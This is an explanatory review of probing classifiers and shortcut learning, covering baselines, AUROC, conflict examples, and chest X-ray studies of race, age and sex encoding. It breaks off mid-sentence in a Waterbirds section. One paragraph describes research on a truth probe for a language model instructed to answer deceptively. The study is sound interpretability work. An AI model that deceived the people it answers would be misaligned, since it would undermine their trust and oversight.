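# Probing a trained model's representations to find the features it relies on

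## What a probe is and what it can be asked

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers inside a larger model that has already been trained. The larger model might classify photographs or continue a text, and the property might be a patient's age, a word's part of speech, or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts the property well, those numbers carry some information about it.

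A neural network works in layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. This list is the representation of the input at that layer (authors also write "embedding", "activations" or "hidden state"). Training determines the numbers and nobody assigns meanings to them, so a person who looks at the list sees only numbers. Researchers use a probe to test the representation for one property at a time, including properties that the makers never intended the model to pick up.

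*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2022), traces the method to two papers on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm assigns to words based on the contexts they appear in. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on embeddings in seven languages to predict grammatical properties such as case, tense and part of speech. With one common type of embedding, the classifier got the part of speech right 94.4% of the time. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, by Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), did much the same for facts about countries and cities, such as whether a country belongs to the World Bank. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at each of many layers inside image classifiers. They called these linear classifiers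 "probes" and compared them to thermometers that take readings in many places without affecting what they measure.

### The procedure

A model can be written as two parts. An encoder h turns the input x into a representation h(x), and an output part c turns that representation into an answer, so the full model computes c(h(x)). The researcher chooses where to split the model. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) splits it just before the last layer, which makes h almost the entire network. Other researchers pick a layer in the middle or try every layer in turn. The probe g takes the same representation and predicts the property as g(h(x)).

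An experiment then runs as follows.

1. Collect inputs and label each one with the property of interest, z. These are the probe data, and they need not come from the model's own training set.
2. Run every input through the frozen model, meaning that its weights stay fixed, and store h(x) at the chosen layer.
3. Train the probe g on part of the stored pairs of h(x) and z.
4. Score the probe on the rest.

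Running the model is the slow step, but it happens only once because its representations can be stored. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second when each had to pass through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 6,000 a second when they read stored representations from disk.

The examples in step 4 are held-out data, which are needed because a probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise its training labels. The way the data are split also matters. Gupta and colleagues split by country (60% for training, 20% for tuning, 20% for testing), so every test country was new to the probe.

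### Linear and multilayer probes

The usual choice for a yes-or-no property is a linear probe, also known as logistic regression:

g(h(x)) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe places one flat boundary through the space of representations, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. For more than two classes, the probe has one set of weights per class and uses a function called softmax instead of σ. A multilayer probe adds one or more layers before the output, each followed by a nonlinear step such as setting negative numbers to zero, so its boundary can bend.

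A small example shows the difference between linear and multilayer probes. Suppose h(x) holds two numbers, s and t, each +1 or −1 equally often, and t equals s in 90% of cases. A linear probe can read either number perfectly by putting all its weight on that number. But it can't learn to predict whether s and t agree, because no straight line separates the two combinations where they agree from the two where they disagree. Given plenty of data, a linear probe trained with logistic regression ends up with weights close to zero and predicts "agree" every time. A multilayer probe can make the prediction correctly with two hidden units that compute max(0, s − t) and max(0, t − s), since their sum is 0 when s and t agree and 2 when they don't.

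The failed linear probe is still right 90% of the time, because s and t agree that often. An accuracy therefore means little without a baseline, which is the score one can get without using the trained model. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common label; others use an untrained network or surface features of the input. In this report, a property counts as encoded when a probe can predict it from the representation better than a stated baseline can, even if the margin is small. For yes-or-no facts about countries, Gupta and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for guessing the majority answer and 0.96 for a model that received the facts themselves as input.

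Many probe studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy, partly to avoid this trap. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The formula, which appears for instance in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, goes through all such pairs:

AUROC = (number of pairs in which the positive example scores higher) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

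A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gets 0.5. The linear probe that always answers "agree" gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 when ties count as half, even though it is right 90% of the time. AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how well a detector works at the one threshold its user has to choose. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, cautions that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning.

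### Shortcuts and conflict examples

Researchers often use probes to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach.

Held-out data from the same source as the training data can't expose this. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show why with a toy experiment. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions.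 Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test examples puts any such pattern in both sets.

A set of conflict examples does expose a shortcut. These are inputs in which the shortcut and the proper feature point to different answers. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to say whether the digit is below 5, and the colour serves as a shortcut. A digit whose colour points to the wrong answer is a conflict example. In the paper's experiments, the network picked up colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit itself became dominant only later.

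### Three questions about a high score

When a probe does well on held-out data and beats its baseline, the property may be in the representation, or the probe may have learned to compute it. Probes are trained on labels, and a powerful one could learn to compute the property from almost any description of the input. Even the representations of an untrained network can help a probe. Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout a small digit classifier before training it, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% along its random layers.

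According to information theory, no layer holds more information about the input than the one before it, because a layer can only pass on what it receives. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the 1,000 categories it had learned to recognise, the error fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the deepest layer they probed. The network had changed the information into a form that a linear probe could use. They compare the raw input to a photograph of a lion printed as computer code, which contains all the information in the picture but can't be read quickly enough to warn anyone of the danger.

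Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Many favour linear probes, while others, as Belinkov reports, argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. Both positions make sense, but they concern different quantities. A simple probe seems better for finding out what a model has made easy to extract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the default in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They point out that success with a complex probe may show only that the property can be computed from the representation. Researchers can also check how much a probe achieves by itself by using control tasks, which have random labels that the probe can only memorise.

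Even a weak probe may detect a property correlated with the one it was trained to predict, rather than that property itself. In a harmless example from Gupta and colleagues, a classifier predicted countries' telephone calling codes well, even though few texts discuss them. It could do so because calling codes follow geography (those starting with 2 are mostly African, for instance), and word embeddings contain plenty of geographic information. The classifier did worse than its baseline on countries' numeric ISO codes, which follow a roughly alphabetical order instead.

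The same can happen with s and t. If a representation holds only s, a probe trained to predict t will learn to output s and be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the definition above, t is encoded, but the probe is wrong on every conflict example, where s and t differ. Held-out data from the same source would not reveal this, so the probe data need conflict examples as much as the model's test data do.

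Belinkov says early work largely took for granted that the model uses the property a probe finds. Probing can't show this, because researchers train the probe g on the output of h and never use c, the output part of the model. To find out, they have to intervene by changing the property in the representation while the model runs. The model uses the property if this changes its output.

### Two models with the same representation

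The two-number example shows how much the information a representation encodes can differ from the information a model uses. Let s be the right answer and t a shortcut that works in 90% of cases. Two models share an encoder and therefore have the same representation, (s, t). Model A outputs the sign of s, and Model B outputs the sign of 0.6s + 0.8t.

B's answer always equals t, because t has the larger weight. When s and t agree, B's sum is 1.4 or −1.4 and its answer is correct. When they differ, the sum has the same sign as t. For example, if s = +1 and t = −1, the sum is −0.2 and B's answer is −1.

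| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for s | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a probe for t | 100% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy on all examples | 100% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy on conflict examples | 100% | 0% |
| Answers that change when t is flipped | none | all |
| Answers that change when s is flipped | all | none |

No probe on this representation, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the two models, because they differ only in c. The conflict examples and the interventions can. Overall accuracy hints at the difference here only because t sometimes disagrees with s. If t and s had agreed in every available example, both models would have scored 100%.

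Li and colleagues measure this difference with two kinds of input pairs. When two inputs have the same s but different t, the right answers always match, and so do A's, but B's never do. When they have the same t but different s, the right answers never match, but B's always do. The resulting measure of shortcut bias combines the two kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1, on which A scores 0 and B scores 1.

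In the last row of the table, flipping s never changes B's answer, even though B gives s a weight of 0.6, a probe reads s perfectly, and s is the right answer. Flipping s does change the size of the sum, from 1.4 to 0.2 or the other way round, so someone who recorded B's confidence instead of its answer would conclude that B uses s. Anyone who claims that a model uses a feature therefore has to state which output they mean.

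Real models show milder versions of this split. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads truth from the language model Gemma 2 9B when the model had been instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the representation down into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a sum of components, only a few of which are active at once. They then ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they built the rankings on one half of the statements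 and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the order of the effects seems more reliable than their size.

Models also differ in how much the directions a probe finds influence their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover a concept's broader category from all four models studied. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions the probes found often had little influence on the words the model predicted.

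A probe also tests only for a property that someone thought to label, which Belinkov lists as a limit of the method. Zheng and colleagues try to avoid this limit by including c in the search. They collect inputs from different classes that the model assigns to the same class, some correctly and some incorrectly. With h and c frozen, they then look for a small set of directions in the representation that alone is enough for c to predict that class. Whatever the inputs share along those directions is a candidate shortcut, which nobody had to label beforehand.

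## Chest X-ray models that encode race, age and illness

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race on three large collections of chest X-rays. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. When the team tested each network on the two collections it wasn't trained on, the AUROCs were still 0.91 to 0.98.

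The team looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Networks still scored about 0.95 after the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of each image to hide differences in bone density. Blanking out any one ninth of the image also made little difference, so the information seems to be spread over the whole image.

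The researchers trained these networks to recognise race. A network might also learn to do so while being trained to detect disease, and could then assess patients differently by race without any doctor noticing. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested for this with a probe in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same paper. They trained a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then removed its last layer, froze the remaining weights and trained a new last layer to predict race from the same representation. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients, with each group compared to the other two.

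Gichoya and colleagues inferred that disease detectors are likely to learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The 2022 version likewise concludes that models "appear to make use of this capability", although they add that their study didn't establish any new racial disparities. They based the inference on both their own result and earlier reports that chest X-ray models wrongly classify more Black and female patients as healthy. Those reports make the inference understandable, but the probe experiment can't establish it. The experiment compares the probe with chance, not with a network that never learned to detect disease. Like any probe experiment, it also leaves out the model's own output layer.

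### The same probe on networks that never learned disease

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing baselines. The researchers used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and divided the patients into training and test sets exactly as Gichoya's team had. Their "supervised prediction layer information test", or SPLIT, is a linear probe on the last representation before the output, which in a DenseNet-121 holds 1,024 numbers.

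They applied it to four networks with the same architecture. One was trained to detect disease using data from all patients, and another using data from White patients only. A third was trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The fourth was untrained, with random weights.

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
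| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The figures are AUROCs for predicting each racial group against the other two. The probe did about as well on the detector trained on White patients and on the photograph network as it did on the ordinary disease detector. The first could not have learned a link between race and disease, because race never varied in its training data, and the second was trained without X-rays. Even the random network kept a good deal of information about race, since its layers scramble the image without destroying everything in it. The results on MIMIC-CXR followed the same pattern. For sex, the probe scored above 0.90 on all the networks except the random one.

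Whether the disease detector encodes race therefore depends on the baseline. It beats the random network by 0.05 to 0.11, but the photograph network by at most 0.01. Training on photographs made race easier to read from the representation, and training to detect disease added almost nothing. The photograph network seems the better baseline for judging whether medical training taught a model to recognise race. This comparison doesn't show whether the detector uses race, because the output layer could use the information wherever it came from.

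Glocker and colleagues describe a positive probe result as necessary, but not sufficient, for showing that a model uses an attribute. It is necessary because a linear probe can copy the weights w of the detector's output layer, which computes a score w · h(x) for each disease. If a disease's score tends to be higher for one racial group than for the others, a probe with the same weights can predict race better than chance. So if even the best linear probe does no better than chance, the score can't tend to be higher for any one group.

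The result isn't sufficient to show that the model uses race, because the probe's weights don't have to match w. Glocker and colleagues compare their test to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. It would detect every model that uses race, but nobody knows how many of its positive results are false.

They explain this with points that have a colour and a shape, where each point is described by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The tasks of predicting colour and predicting shape can relate in three ways:

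- **Separate features.** Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network that has learned colour needs to keep only x₁, so a probe for shape fails.
- **Shared features with different weights.** Both tasks need both numbers but combine them differently. For example, colour might be the sign of x₁ + x₂ and shape the sign of x₁ − x₂. A network that has learned colour must keep both numbers, so a probe can predict shape perfectly even though shape is no help in predicting colour.
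- **Shared features with the same weights.** Colour and shape go together in the data, so one combination of the numbers predicts both. A network that separates the colours also separates the shapes.

A failed probe suggests that the two tasks use separate features. If the probe succeeds, the tasks may share only features or also the weights applied to them, and a perfect score is possible in either case. There is reason to suspect that the model's answers depend on the second attribute only when the tasks share weights. Glocker and colleagues think the photograph network is probably a case of shared features with different weights, in which edges and textures that help tell animals apart also help identify race in X-rays.

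To find out which kind of sharing applies to the disease detector, they trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary detector, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.87 for recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding. Its AUROC was about 0.17 higher on average for predicting race and about 0.07 higher for predicting sex. The ordinary detector had therefore left out much of the racial information in the images, or made it hard to extract.

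They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a representation varies most. In the network trained on all three tasks, patients differed by sex mainly along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race along the third and fourth. These directions are always perpendicular to each other, so the network seems to encode race and disease largely separately. In the ordinary detector, disease varied along the first direction, and the plots showed no obvious pattern for race.

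The plots cover only four of the 1,024 directions, and statistical tests did find some differences, notably in how the detector's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed for Black and White patients. With the same threshold for all patients, the detector found 71% of the effusions in Black patients and 77% of those in White patients. It also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, 16% against 21%. Resampling the test patients so that the groups matched in age and disease rates barely changed these gaps, though it removed a similar disparity for X-rays with no abnormal finding. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detector uses race, but they warn that a weak dependence might not show up in their plots.

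### Training networks to encode age more or less strongly

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) changed how strongly networks encode an attribute and measured the effect on the networks' fairness. This is more direct than comparing directions in one network. The researchers concentrated on age, which is a harder case than race because many diseases are more common in older people, so a model may be right to use age. They therefore call the use of an attribute a shortcut only when it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

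Their main experiment used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and went as follows.

1. Build a network with two output layers on one shared representation. One output predicts effusion and the other predicts age.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes information about age into the representation, a negative factor pushes it out, and zero leaves an ordinary effusion detector.
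3. Train networks with 25 different factors and five random starting points each, which makes 125 networks.
4. Freeze each network, train a linear probe to predict age, and record its average error in years.
5. Measure how unfair each network is, and calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness.

A rank correlation (here, Spearman's) measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

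The measure of unfairness is called separation. The researchers fit one logistic curve to show how the detector's chance of answering "effusion" changes with age among patients who have an effusion, and another among patients who don't. If β₁ and β₀ are the slopes of the two curves, then

separation = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A separation of 0 means neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate changes with age. A separation of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade of life, because e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105.

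On the ordinary effusion detector, the probe predicted age with an error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everybody gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained from the start to predict age has an error of 6.4. The detector had therefore encoded some information about age, but much less than the images contain.

Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with a biased training set and a balanced one. For the biased set, they dropped many older patients without an effusion and younger patients with one. For the balanced set, they dropped patients until those with and without an effusion had roughly matching ages. They also ran the test on the acne predictions of a model that classifies skin conditions.

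| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Effusion, balanced | close to none | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 (not significant) |

A large error means the network encodes little about age, so a negative correlation means that stronger encoding goes with less fairness. The effect was small in the original effusion data, strong in the biased data and undetectable in the balanced data.

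A comparison within this experiment is probably the best evidence in the literature on X-rays that how well a network encodes a feature doesn't determine how much it relies on it. Brown and colleagues picked out the networks on which the probe's error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years. These all encoded age about equally well, so nobody could have told from the probe's scores which had been trained on biased data. But the average separation was 0.0016, or a difference of 1.6% per decade, for networks trained on balanced data, and 0.0384, or 47% per decade, for those trained on biased data.

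The same method did find a link for race. Among networks trained on CheXpert to detect an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.469. The correlation is positive here because the researchers measured encoding by the probe's AUROC rather than its error. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary detector and just as accurate. So the concern that Gichoya's team raised is justified for at least this task, although Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence of it for other tasks on the same dataset.

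Acne patients were far younger than the other patients. The acne model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Its separation, between 0.058 and 0.076, was higher than that of the effusion detectors trained on biased data. But making the model encode age more or less strongly didn't change its fairness in any consistent way. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning doesn't appear to be the cause, and suggest other possible causes, such as a condition that looks different in different groups of patients, or labels of uneven quality.

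That conclusion may be a little too firm. The correlation for acne was −0.177 (p = 0.075), not far from the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. It would be safer to say that the test detected no link than that there is none.

Shortcut testing also evaluates a way of training rather than any one finished model. Each of the 125 networks has its own weights, and training them to encode more or less information about age could change their representations in other ways too. As Brown and colleagues say, the method shows whether shortcut learning is statistically present in a training setup, but not how much it matters. It also requires the training data and the means to train the model many times, which a hospital that has bought a finished product is unlikely to have.

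### Encoding as a warning sign

A larger study found that encoding and unfairness were quite consistently correlated. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the patient attribute, and the training method and its settings. Some of the methods were designed to make models fairer. They measured encoding with a linear probe on the frozen representation. They measured unfairness as the difference between two patient groups in the rate at which sick patients were declared healthy, the more dangerous error.

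Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between the groups defined by that attribute. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding, 0.81 for age in recognising enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race in recognising effusion, and 0.59 for sex in recognising collapsed lungs. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it, but they interpret the correlations as a sign that models use demographic information as a shortcut. The correlations are consistent with that interpretation, but the networks compared differ in more than how much demographic information they encode. For example, a training setting that lets a network rely on any pattern in the data might increase both the encoding and the gap without one causing the other.

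The results on new hospitals are a better reason to pay attention to probes. A developer usually has data from one place and has to choose a network that will be fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested eight ways of making this choice on five outside collections, in 42 combinations of collection, disease and attribute. Choosing the network from which a probe could predict the attribute least well led to smaller fairness gaps at the new sites than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. A probe score can help with this choice even if it doesn't show what the model does with the attribute.

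In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a newer kind of model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of disease labels. A linear probe on its frozen representation recognised female patients with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, and Black patients with 0.78. Three experienced radiologists identified race only slightly better than chance from the same 480 X-rays. CheXzero also missed disease more often in female, Black and younger patients, and the researchers suggest that its encoding of these attributes could explain this disparity.

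### What happens when the attribute is removed

If a model's diagnoses depend on an attribute, removing the attribute from the representation should make them worse, or at least different. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with 24 attributes. Four were demographic (age, sex, race and body-mass index) and 20 were illnesses from the patients' hospital records. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, and the task was to detect ten findings, such as effusion and an enlarged heart. The main analysis used six frozen general-purpose image models, four of which had been trained only on ordinary, non-medical pictures.

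The method is called residualisation and is a simple form of erasure, which researchers also use on language models. It works in four steps.

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each number in the representation X from the attribute a. Call the prediction X̂(a).
2. Subtract the prediction to get a new representation, X̃ = X − X̂(a).
3. Train a new linear classifier to detect the finding from X̃.
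4. Calculate the loss, AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃), where the first term is the score of a classifier trained on the original representation.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the prediction X̂(a) takes only two values, one for each group of patients. Subtracting it shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, so that the two groups' averages almost match. The match isn't exact because the regression includes a small penalty on large weights. A linear probe can then no longer use the difference between the averages.

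| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe | AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Liver disease | 0.706 | under 0.001 |

The losses are averages over the six models and ten findings. Sex was the easiest attribute to read, and removing it caused almost no loss. Heart failure was harder to read, but removing it caused the largest loss. Kidney injury and liver disease were equally easy to read, but removing kidney injury caused at least ten times as much loss as removing liver disease.

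An attribute's association with a finding in the patient data predicted the loss much better. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the finding in patients with the attribute divided by the odds in patients without it. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the losses, and adding the probe's score to the regression explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The attributes also ranked in nearly the same order across the six models, although the models differed widely in design and training.

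Part of this relationship probably comes from the method. Patients with heart failure often have enlarged hearts and fluid in their lungs, which are among the findings the classifier has to detect. The average difference between patients with and without heart failure therefore includes visible signs of those findings, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence a good classifier should use. So the 0.018 for heart failure is not evidence of a shortcut. Kim and colleagues similarly say that a loss doesn't show reliance on the attribute itself, as opposed to image features that go along with it.

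### What a small loss means

Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal. If the old classifier had relied on race, the new one could make up for the loss by giving more weight to something else. The figures for sex and race therefore don't show that the old classifiers ignored them.

Model B from the previous section shows how wrong the conclusion can be. It computes 0.6s + 0.8t, where s is the right answer and t is a shortcut that agrees with s in 90% of cases, so the model's answer always follows t. Its AUROC is still 0.99, because it ranks a pair wrongly only when both examples are conflict examples, which happens in 1% of pairs.

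Removing t replaces s with s − 0.8t and t with 0, because the average of s is 0.8 when t = +1 and −0.8 when t = −1. The first number is then 0.2 or 1.8 when the right answer is +1, and −0.2 or −1.8 when it is −1. A retrained classifier can read the right answer from its sign and gets an AUROC of 1.0. The loss is 0.99 − 1.0 = −0.01. By this measure B didn't depend on the shortcut at all, although flipping t would have changed every answer it gave.

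A small loss does show that a linear classifier can do without the attribute, so a hospital could remove sex from these representations while losing almost no accuracy. To find out whether the original classifier used the attribute, one would have to keep its weights, feed it the changed representation and record which of its answers change. In the example, B's answers would change on every conflict example.

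The removal was also incomplete, since a multilayer probe that Kim and colleagues trained on the representations after the subtraction still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Shifting two groups until their averages match leaves other differences, such as how widely each group spreads in different directions. A linear classifier can make little use of these differences, but a classifier with more layers could use them, and so could a model that a hospital trains further on its own patients. Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure one of linear use. For five of the attributes, they also tried a method that removes curved relationships as well as straight ones. The order stayed the same, with heart failure and age having the largest effects and race and sex the smallest, though race and sex now had a small effect.

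### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues links encoding to unfairness, but Kim and colleagues found that removing race did not improve fairness. In their six main models, the AUROC for detecting a finding differed by an average of 0.071 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest scores. The difference was 0.070 after they removed race, and 0.079 after they also removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation. In CheXzero, too, removing race lowered the AUROC by only 0.0013, while the gap between racial groups was 0.059. They attribute such gaps mainly to differences between patient groups in how common the findings are and what they look like.

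But the two studies measure different gaps. Kim and colleagues compare AUROCs calculated within each racial group. Removing race subtracts the same amount from the representation of every patient in a group, so a fixed linear classifier shifts all their scores equally. The group's AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of those scores. Any change has to come from retraining the classifier, so it isn't surprising that the gap hardly moved.

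Yang and colleagues compare error rates at a fixed threshold, and these do change when a whole group's scores shift. For example, the effusion detector that Glocker and colleagues examined had an AUROC of 0.86 for both Black and White patients, but it detected a smaller share of the effusions in Black patients because their scores tended to be lower. A model that used race as a shortcut could easily produce this pattern, and comparing AUROCs within groups would not reveal it. Kim and colleagues do report threshold-based gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 for age and race, but their removal experiments track the AUROC gaps.

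The two studies also trained their models differently. Yang and colleagues trained every layer of their networks to detect disease, so training could build a shortcut into the representation. Kim and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of frozen, general-purpose representations, so we can't learn much from their results about networks that hospitals train end to end. They list this as an open question.

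### Finding where the shortcuts are in the image

None of these methods shows what in the X-ray a shortcut consists of. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, look for this with the help of a separately trained attribute model. It is not a probe, since it has its own weights and works from the image and not from the audited model's representation. They compare three networks:

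- the audited network, which detects the disease and may have learned a shortcut;
- an attribute network, which predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex;
- a reference network, which detects the disease but learned from data in which the attribute and the disease were unrelated.

For each X-ray, the researchers compute an attribution map for every network. This is an estimate of how much each part of the image contributed to that network's answer. They lay a grid over the image and rank the squares by their contribution, which gives three lists of ranks: u for the audited network, v for the attribute network and w for the reference network. They then use linear regression to take out of u and v whatever w can predict, and correlate the remainders:

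shortcut alignment = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w))

A high value means that the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same places, beyond what detecting the disease would explain. Each square's share of the correlation shows where in the image this happens. A similar calculation, with v and w exchanged, maps the places that matter for detecting the disease.

Earlier work averaged such maps over a whole dataset. But a dataset can contain several shortcuts, each affecting different images, and an average would blur them together. Achara and colleagues instead keep the maps separate and sort them into groups, usually eight, which they call shortcut groups. Their sorting method describes each image's map as a mixture of a few recurring patterns.

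For chest X-rays, they planted a shortcut in their training set from CheXpert, where 90% of the patients with an effusion were female and 90% of those without one were male. The test set had equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and diagnosis, so half of it was conflict examples. The audited networks' accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations, compared with 10 to 12 points for the reference networks. The attribute network recognised sex with 94% accuracy.

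The shortcut maps mostly highlighted the area around the breast shadow and lower parts of the image outside the lungs, while the disease maps highlighted the lungs. This is plausible, since breast shape is an obvious cue to sex and is unrelated to fluid around the lungs. The maps also give more specific information than a probe score can.

The researchers then intervened to test whether the places on the maps affect the audited network's answers. Covering parts of the image was a poor test. In a vision transformer, one of the two types of network they used, covering randomly chosen squares widened the accuracy gap by 23 points, about as much as covering the squares that mattered for the disease. Images with blanked-out squares are unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can disrupt a network's predictions.

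Changing the representation inside the network worked better. Achara and colleagues used the maps of the shortcut groups to turn down the numbers that belonged to shortcut regions and turn up those that belonged to disease regions. In the vision transformer, the first round cut the gap by 12.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.2 points. After five rounds, with new maps each time, the gap had fallen by 20.3 points and accuracy was 0.4 points lower than at the start. Turning down randomly shuffled regions did not change the gap, so the effect depends on which regions are turned down. However, some of the first round's benefit may come from strengthening the disease regions rather than weakening the shortcut.

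In the other type of network, a ResNet-50, the same intervention reduced the gap by only 0.1 points on average, with wide variation between training runs. Maps made for each individual image reduced it by 5.2 points. Achara and colleagues also caution that their maps don't establish causes. A square can count towards shortcut alignment when both networks give it more weight than the reference network would predict, or when both give it less. The attribute network, like a probe, also needs labels for the attribute.

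## Bird classifiers that follow the background

With chest X-rays, it is hard to say how much a disease detector should rely on a patient's age or sex. Researchers avoid this difficulty when they build the shortcut themselves. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) does this with Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto landscapes from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and about 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background works as a shortcut.

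The 4,795 training images fall into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two groups are the conflict examples. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images but wrong on every conflict example. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

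Sagawa's team trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly, including the conflict examples. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

### Training a new last layer

A classifier with this record may never have learned what a waterbird looks like. Or it may have learned this and still given the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found out which by using a linear probe as a replacement for the last layer:

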